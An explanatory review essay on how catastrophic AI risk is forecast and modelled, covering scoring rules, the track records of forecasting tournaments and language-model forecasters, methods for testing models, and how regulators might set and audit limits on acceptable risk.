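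*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of scenarios to test AI governance policies and choosing policies that can adapt as events unfold. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, takes a similar approach to the economics of automation. It compares 81 packages of incentives and disincentives across thousands of simulated futures, which vary in how quickly automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far different tasks depend on one another.

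Sytsma distinguishes between horizontal automation, in which machines take over more tasks from people, and vertical automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. All the best-performing policy packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever their aim. A government that wants to keep growth at its historical rate while limiting inequality might also moderately discourage horizontal automation. The best choice depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without encouragement.

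The first finding held for several aims, which makes it more useful than a policy that is best under a single forecast. But Sytsma notes that researchers still need better ways to tell the two kinds of automation apart within a company or industry. A tax break for one kind is hard to design if officials can't distinguish it from the other. His measure of robustness, the probability of reaching a desired outcome across the simulated futures, also depends on how he sampled those futures.

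The study measures growth in income and inequality, so a policy that did well in it could still raise the risk of a catastrophe. To include that risk, Sytsma would need to estimate how each package changes it. He could try a wide range of values instead of choosing one, but if the best package depended on the value, the government would still have to judge which values were more likely.

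## How can a model be tested before the outcome is known?

A government choosing between models would normally compare how well each has predicted events so far. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can yet do this for models of catastrophic AI risk. Only a catastrophe could confirm such a model, and people build these models to avoid one. If their precautions work, the record will look the same as if there had never been any danger.

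The psychologist Philip Tetlock tests forecasters' accuracy by having them predict something measurable by a fixed date and then waiting for the result. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that waiting is a poor way to test a prediction that everyone will die. He suggests that we could learn something about large losses of life or money from smaller ones, which AIRO's language models also forecast. But large disasters may have different causes, so accurate forecasts of AI-assisted fraud would be weak evidence about whether people will lose control of an AI system.

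### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score measures calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For a forecast p,

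Brier score = (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters average their scores over many questions, and lower is better. Suppose it rains on 27 days out of 90. The person who always says 30% scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 70% on 30 of the days, of which 21 are wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which six are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores 0.13.

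The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of rain is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% will score 0.16 on average, and one who says 60% or 100% will score a worse 0.20.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works badly for very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe and another gives 3%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.0009, a far smaller difference than almost any ordinary question would produce. Someone who originally found the two forecasts equally credible should now be only 50.7% confident in the lower one. Even if the catastrophe does happen, the scores are close, at 0.994 and 0.941, although one forecaster thought it ten times as likely as the other did.

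Finding out which of these forecasters are right would take about 100 unrelated questions of this kind. If each event has a 3% probability, there is only a 5% chance that none of the 100 happens. If each has a 0.3% probability, that chance is 74%. But whether AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 is only one question. A tenfold difference in the probability of that catastrophe means a tenfold difference in the expected damage.

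### The XPT's first 38 answers

Forecasters do have a record on shorter-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to the outcomes that later occurred.

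| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on AI but worse on some climate questions. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

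Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change, and predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The success of the no-change rule doesn't show that catastrophes are unlikely, because a rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" gets a perfect score until the first one happens.

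The institute has so far found no clear relationship between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views about long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Siding with whoever has the better record therefore can't settle the XPT's disagreement about extinction. Short-range skill may still help with long-range forecasts, since 38 questions could easily miss a modest relationship.

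The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises mainly doubted the later steps, in which AI takes control. Mathematics scores are little evidence about those steps, so the AI results also don't show that superforecasters underestimated the danger.

It is also unclear how much the four AI results should count in the experts' favour. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 under the experts', which would favour the experts by a factor of 65. But all four probably share a cause, since language models improved faster than people expected. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, some specialists regard the underestimates of AI progress between 2022 and 2026 as one big correlated failure. In that case, the four results together are only slightly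 stronger evidence than one result, which favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

Another contest suggests that the superforecasters' error was not isolated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes forecasts of AI benchmark results that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

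The next XPT questions will be settled in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The 2030 answers will test forecasts made eight years ahead, far less than the 78 years between the tournament and 2100.

### Grading LEAP and AI 2027

The first answers to LEAP's questions have come much sooner. In late 2025, its experts' median forecast was that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

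The experts were clearly too cautious on this question, but the test is coarse. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier systems had solved one each, and three different problems between them. One programming test is also a very small part of what the panel forecasts, and none of its forecasts of catastrophe can be checked yet.

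The *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario more fully in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The team compared how fast each measurable quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The results varied a lot. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, another programming test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. A member of the team later said, in an exchange on the website Second Thoughts, that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction.

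The 65% figure depends on how the team combined the results. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, but averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and it didn't want one subject to dominate. That is a fair reason, but the figure would be more convincing if the team had published the weights along with the predictions.

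The result also depends on which version of a prediction the team grades. The length of coding tasks that AI can handle grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central path from the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph that the team had shared widely.

The team judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimated that the actual lead was two months or less. Qualitative predictions are easier to grade generously than numerical ones. One reader objected that the story never said how often a model had to change to count as "frequently updated", and the team admitted that another prediction was already true when it was published.

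Forecasters can overestimate some measures of AI progress while underestimating others. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if computing power and research staff grow more slowly, as the team expects. But this assumes that a delay in 2025 carries over to everything that follows. The grading covers only the opening of the story, and events in 2025 could not test whether superintelligence would arrive or what it would do.

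The less technical parts of such scenarios may deserve less trust. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical forecasts mostly held up, but most of its forecasts about politics, international relations and culture did not. Models of gradual disempowerment depend heavily on how governments and cultures will respond, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks offers them little support.

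### When language models match superforecasters

Language models are building up a forecasting record much faster than people can. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench collects AI systems' probabilities for future events and scores them once the outcomes are known. Some questions are about data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, the best model in an earlier round, had a Brier score of 0.101 and that superforecasters were still ahead. A forecaster who always gave a 68% chance to the outcome that occurred would get about the same score as GPT-4.5.

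In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The highest-ranked system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

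"Statistically indistinguishable" means the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal. The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the institute has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

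The market questions may also be a weaker test than they appear, because entrants are given the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August. Of those with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. An entrant could therefore do well mostly by staying close to the price, but someone forecasting a catastrophe in 2080 has no comparably well-informed market price to follow.

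Risk models also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a disaster if governments restrict a technology. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested language models on these about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study forecasts of cause and effect. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results with a model's forecast, which they can't do with real history.

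### Forecasting growth that might stop

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), by the institute's own researchers, gives the best reason to doubt that success on ForecastBench carries over to catastrophes. The researchers tested around 30 language models on quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and may then suddenly stop growing, such as cases in an epidemic. For each quantity, a model gave five estimates, ranging from a low one that the outcome should exceed 90% of the time to a high one that it should exceed 10% of the time.

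In simulated Freeciv games, more capable models forecast better than weaker ones over short periods but worse over long ones. The correlation between capability and accuracy fell from +0.67 at the shortest range to −0.42 at the longest. Merrill and colleagues found similar long-range failures with real data on Covid-19, measles, US house prices and hyperinflation. The more capable models raised their high estimates in line with the growth, but the growth then stopped. They did better than the weaker models when growth was steady instead of accelerating, even if it ended just as suddenly.

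Noting that growth might stop did not always prevent large errors. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation. It still extrapolated the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

Yes-or-no questions can hide this kind of error. Suppose two models both give an 80% chance of more than 1,000 cases of a disease next month. The first model's high estimate is 5,000 cases and the second's is five million. If 500 cases occur, both models get the same Brier score. Merrill and colleagues therefore recommend also using a score that covers the whole range of possible outcomes, which would penalise the second model much more. The institute planned to add questions scored this way to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

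AI progress and AI-assisted crime could both grow quickly and then slow down, so the same weakness could make language models overestimate the risk. But past forecasts of AI progress have more often been too low. It isn't clear which error would be larger in a forecast like AIRO's.

### Changing the inputs

Modellers can also test the model itself. Sensitivity analysis is the easiest test because it needs no outcomes. In the earlier cybercrime example, 1,000 criminals with a 1% success rate cause $5 million of damage a year. If the success rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the damage ranges from $2.5 million to $10 million. If the number of criminals could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, it ranges from $500,000 to $50 million. Better evidence on the number of criminals would therefore improve the estimate more than better evidence on the success rate.

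Inputs can also affect each other's influence, so changing them one at a time can mislead. Shapley values account for this by averaging each input's effect over every order in which a modeller could change the inputs. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same ranking of importance when different experts supply the numbers. If they do, the model is at least internally coherent.

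Sensitivity analysis can show that a result depends on one shaky guess, but it can't reveal a cause the modeller left out, such as institutional recovery, which Sahoo's model omits.

### Predicting the past

In backtesting, a modeller gives the model only the information available at some earlier date and compares its predictions with what followed. This could show, for example, that a cybercrime model regularly predicts three times the actual damage. But the comparison requires a reliable record of past losses. If a model predicts $10 million of damage for a year in which one source records $4 million and another $30 million, the modeller can't tell whether the prediction was too high or too low.

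Language models are especially hard to backtest because they may have had access to the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, slightly better than the median superforecaster's 0.111. Later information had leaked into 1.65% of the system's search results, and with so small a lead, even a few leaks could matter.

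A successful backtest also says little about conditions that the past didn't include, such as criminals using AI systems far more capable than today's.

### Testing one link by experiment

Researchers can sometimes test a single step in a risk model before any harm occurs. For example, they can run a randomised trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such results with the model's estimate before using them to update the model. Otherwise the modeller would be checking the model against data already used to update it.

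A trial published in 2026 tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work in biology. Of the novices who could use language models, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The result counts against any risk model built on the assumption that AI systems of that generation would make novices much more successful in the laboratory.

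The trial is weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need a little over 300 people in each group. The trial also used AI systems from mid-2025, so newer ones might help more. It couldn't show whether AI would help trained biologists, or how many people would attempt an attack.

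The AI Futures Project has already corrected an estimate in *AI 2027* because of a trial in software engineering. METR found that experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. The AI Futures Project, which had published its scenario before the result came out, later said it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the time. That mistake is the main reason its forecast of AI's help with research was graded as behind pace. Without a trial, the team would have had to rely on programmers' own impressions, which METR found to be unreliable.

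### Keeping track of assumptions

A model that was accurate when it was built can become outdated. For example, an estimate that only skilled hackers can carry out a certain attack may be right in January but wrong by June because a new AI system has been released. Jackson and colleagues therefore want modellers to record the evidence for each assumption and how confident they are in it, so that they can see which parts of the model to change when new information arrives.

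Participants in their workshop didn't agree on how often to update models, but generally thought that new evidence, as well as regular scheduling, should prompt a review. The release of a much more capable system or the appearance of a new kind of attack would be a good reason for one. Monitoring depends on information that outsiders may not have, such as AI companies' records of how criminals use their products. It also can't cover assumptions that nobody thought to write down.

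### Comparing models, as climate scientists do

Climate scientists compare results from several models built by different teams. Differences between the results can show which assumptions matter most. Jackson and colleagues think AI risk modelling should work in a similar way.

Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters use, is one way to weight models by how well they predicted past outcomes. Suppose two models of bank fraud start with equal weight. The first had given a 60% chance to the level of fraud that occurred this year, and the second 20%. By Bayes' rule, the first gets 75% of the weight and the second 25%. If their estimates of the chance of a banking crisis next year are 1% and 9%, the combined estimate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 9%, or 3%, compared with 5% under equal weights.

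The first model has more weight because it predicted ordinary fraud better, but it may be no better at predicting a crisis. If the two models differed only on the chance of a catastrophe, 0.3% in one and 3% in the other, a year without a catastrophe would hardly change their weights.

Comparing models can reveal errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they all share. In the XPT, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation, yet both groups still underestimated AI progress. Risk models that all leave out the same route to a disaster could also agree closely and still be wrong.

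Somebody also has to summarise the results, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does in climate science. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop liked the idea of an equivalent for AI. But they noted that governments can put pressure on the panel because it works by consensus, and that it has tended to understate how fast the climate would change. AI companies would have similar reasons to push for low estimates. Such pressure would be easier to spot if an AI panel published each model's result alongside its agreed summary.

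## Should governments act on these estimates?

Governments have to decide how to regulate AI before anyone can check the forecasts of catastrophe. Harford recounts that in 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A government that believed him would presumably make AI its top priority.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard these estimates. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compares them to a claim that there is an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, which nobody would act on without asking for evidence. They republished the essay in 2026 because they thought the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

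### No past cases, no theory and no record

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. The estimate might change by 20% if they choose different records, but it would still be accurate enough for insurance. People have suggested estimating the risk of human extinction from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

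A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use nuclear test data to work out what size of impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory, because the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

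Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents the Manhattan Project as a model for handling an alarming possibility. In 1942 the project's scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated that it could not. But they had the physics to settle the question, so the example doesn't show what a government should do about a danger that nobody can yet calculate.

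A forecaster with neither data nor theory could still point to a record of accuracy. But long-range forecasts are hard to test, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can also have a good record while habitually exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they would need about a trillion questions before their Brier scores reliably showed who is better.

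That number depends heavily on the set-up. With the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, it falls to about 100 million. It falls to roughly 100,000 if both forecasters answer the same questions, and to roughly 1,000 if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%. Even 1,000 is too many in practice, because there aren't that many unrelated catastrophes to ask about.

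Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that selection bias makes the published estimates too high, both those from forecasters and those from AI researchers. They set aside possible reasons the estimates could be too low, because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom have the burden of proof.

### Who has to justify the risk?

This burden of proof comes from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would hurt the people and companies that benefit from such models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could justify this to them by citing a speculative danger.

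The principle can also support restrictions. If a company releases a system that might cause a catastrophe, it exposes the public to a risk that reasonable people could refuse to accept. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says the people who carry most of the AI risk don't make the decisions, and compares them to the public before the 2008 financial crisis. She says this even though she thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks.

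Governments that require justification must still decide whether regulators have to show that a system is dangerous or developers have to show that it is safe.

### What the critics exempt

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. They accept forecasts of AI catastrophe as academic research and think such forecasts may help private companies. For public policy, they favour forecasts of things people can observe fairly soon, such as AI's effects on the job market.

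Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as doing as well as people in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition was too weak for the result to matter much to policy.

They still want governments to act, and they recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), says governments are drastically underinvesting in protection against AI risks. It counts slow damage of the kind Kasirzadeh describes among these risks, such as the decline of journalism as chatbots send fewer readers to news sites.

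They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of the original essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse. The reader accepted that policies should be useful if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be useful if it is high. This is a strong reply, because a claim that a policy would increase the risk also needs evidence.

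### Saying "negligible" also implies a number

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that someone who calls a risk "negligible" has already made a rough estimate, but one that other people can't interpret reliably. She cites a survey in which 23 NATO officers assigned widely different probabilities to the same everyday expressions of likelihood.

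People can misread numbers too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, estimated the chance of doom at 15% and considered this optimistic. In their view, an optimistic figure would be about a thousand times lower. *We're all going to die?* accepts percentages as long as everyone reads them as degrees of belief.

One advantage of numerical estimates is that other people can check them for consistency. In an example of Hickman's, someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. They also see a 1% chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, which would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have found this mistake if they had written only that the risk was "tiny" and might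 become "worrying".

Numbers also make changes of opinion easier to follow. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate reached 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Newspapers had published confident headlines saying that Russia would not invade. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of this kind of political event, so the example is weak evidence that anyone can forecast extinction.

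### When the exact figure matters

A government may not need an accurate probability if it would make the same decision at every plausible figure. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction warrant much the same response. Whether that is true depends on what a government would have to give up to respond.

Suppose a precaution costs c dollars per person per year and removes a fraction f of the yearly risk of a global catastrophe. If the catastrophe would do D dollars of harm per person, the precaution pays for itself when the yearly risk is above

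p = c / (f × D)

If the catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity, each person has a one-in-ten chance of dying in it. Valuing a life at $1 million, a tenth of the US figure that Jones uses, makes D $100,000. If the precaution removes a tenth of the risk (f = 0.1), f × D is $10,000. The table compares the break-even risk with three forecasts for 2100: the 2.1% that The Irish Times quotes from the XPT, the LEAP experts' 5% and AIRO's 12.3%.

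| Cost per person per year | Break-even yearly risk | Same risk by 2100, if constant | Worthwhile at 2.1%? | At 5%? | At 12.3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.01% | 0.7% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $5 | 0.05% | 3.6% | No | Yes | Yes |
| $100 | 1% | 52% | No | No | No |

A government could accept the $1 precaution and reject the $100 one without deciding which forecast to believe. It would have to choose between the forecasts only for the $5 precaution. Precautions that cost about $1 are conceivable, since Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up cites a 2019 report that put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries.

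The precaution's effectiveness matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. If the $1 precaution removes only 1% of the risk, it breaks even at a 7.1% risk by 2100, so it is no longer worth taking at 5%. If it increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear restrictions would, a higher probability of catastrophe strengthens the case against it.

An accurate forecast of catastrophe wouldn't show which precautions work. Harford retells a story about a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company had not thought about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could know the exact risk from AI and still spend its money guarding against the wrong kind of disaster.

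The calculation also requires an estimate of the risk without the precaution, which most forecasts don't give separately. A comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. A forecaster would correctly put the risk of impact near zero, but that would not be a good reason to cancel the deflection mission. Some forecasters may likewise give low estimates of AI risk because they expect governments to regulate AI, in which case their estimates are not an argument against regulation.

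Including future generations greatly lowers the level of risk that would justify a precaution. Suppose extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, each also valued at $1 million. Even the $100 precaution would then be worthwhile at a yearly extinction risk of one in 125,000. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. The table avoids this problem because it counts only people alive now.

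### What the law asks for

The most direct call for risk modelling is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Jackson and colleagues explain that, under Measure 3.3, providers of the most advanced models should model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. The code doesn't define the state of the art, and specialists haven't agreed on it, so a regulator would find it hard to show that a company's risk model was inadequate.

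California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results, along with their plans for reducing those risks. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and to report critical safety incidents.

These laws fit sudden disasters better than slow ones. Jackson and colleagues describe SB 53 as covering risks that could contribute to events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could meet that definition, but a gradual loss of human influence over government might not cause any deaths or happen on a particular date. The economic damage from slow changes could easily exceed $1 billion, but a developer would struggle to connect it to a particular event or to separate its own contribution from those of other companies.

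The EU's term "systemic risk" seems to leave more room for slow harms, but a duty to use the best available methods does little to address harms that those methods barely cover.

National risk registers have a similar difficulty. Touzet and colleagues describe the UK's register, which places dangers on a grid by likelihood and impact so that officials can compare, say, a pandemic with a cyberattack. A slow harm has no obvious place on such a grid, because its impact depends on how far ahead the assessors look. Suppose that overreliance on AI costs a country $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second, and so on. Assessors who look one year ahead will count a loss of $1 billion, while those who look 30 years ahead will count $465 billion.

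### How much risk is too much?

A regulator who has to approve or reject an AI system needs a limit on acceptable risk as well as an estimate of the risk. In 2024, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks that list the capabilities that would trigger extra precautions. Jackson and colleagues object that most of these limits are too vague to enforce consistently. For example, a common limit is "meaningful uplift", or significant help, for someone trying to make a biological weapon, but it is unclear whether raising that person's chance of success from 5% to 6% would count.

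Some laws avoid the need to estimate a probability by banning a danger outright. International treaties prohibit chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, and the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI as an "unacceptable risk". But a ban requires a clear description of what is banned, which is much easier to write for a landmine than for an AI system that might escape human control.

The main alternative is to set numerical limits on risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* claims that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years (about 2.1% a year) as "intolerable" and would probably require action. The claim is convincing if catastrophe means a million deaths, since few people would want a nuclear plant with a 2% yearly chance of killing that many.

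It is less convincing for the Delphi study's full definition, which also includes financial losses of over $100 billion. According to the study, 10% is a reference level for comparing risks, and small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below it. For false information, the average estimate was 12.8%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.9% to 18.1%, so the experts' answers don't clearly put that risk above 10%.

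A better limit would become stricter as the harm increased. Suppose a regulator tolerated a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that an AI system would kill 50 people. To keep expected deaths the same, it would have to set the limit for a million deaths at one in 20 million. Many people would want an even lower limit, because a disaster on that scale could also destroy the institutions that help survivors recover.

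The burden of proof may matter more than the exact limit, because nobody could currently show that an AI system met a limit of one in 20 million. If developers have to prove that their systems are safe, the limit would be a reason to block the release of any system that might be capable of the harm it covers, whereas it would have almost no effect if regulators have to prove that a system is dangerous.

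Touzet and colleagues leave the level of tolerable risk to policymakers and democratic debate, but they propose setting it in advance. This would make it harder for a regulator to relax the limit after a popular product exceeded it.

### Who should build and check the models?

Touzet and colleagues suggest one arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with the limits before allowing a system to be released. Developers know the most about their own systems but also have the most to gain from a low estimate.

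Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also wanted developers to produce the basic models and outside evaluators to be free to challenge or extend them using their own information. Jackson and colleagues warn against letting the same organisation advise and audit a developer. They suggest research into assigning auditors at random, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one.

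Participants mentioned insurers as a possible model for this kind of institution, because they combine technical knowledge with standard ways of assessing risk. But insurers may avoid the largest risks. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their follow-up that the insurance market Lloyd's doesn't cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, because the losses could be more than insurers can absorb.

Auditors also need information that could be dangerous to publish, such as a detailed model of a biological attack, which might help someone carry it out. Jackson and colleagues recommend publishing the general findings and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. They also recommend legal protection for companies that report a danger in good faith before they have fixed it. Without that protection, a company might keep quiet to avoid being sued. However, a badly written rule could also protect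 careless companies.

Aviation offers a precedent for sharing such information. NASA runs a reporting system that workshop participants said was created because companies were reluctant to give data directly to regulators. An independent body could similarly collect reports from rival AI companies and warn all of them about a shared problem.

Besides political pressure, Jackson and colleagues point to the difficulty of choosing members for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Including many countries and organisations would make the body more legitimate but make agreement harder to reach. A small group of specialists could work faster but might struggle to win trust or obtain information from companies.

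The climate panel publishes a full assessment roughly every six or seven years, but an AI risk model can become outdated within months. An AI panel would need to publish much more often, which would leave less time to negotiate a text that every government accepts.

Even a trusted body with good estimates might not persuade governments to act. In a follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor report that at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemic preparedness since the 2009 swine flu outbreak, and that governments never carried out most of them. They suggest that voters reward politicians for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for preparing for one.
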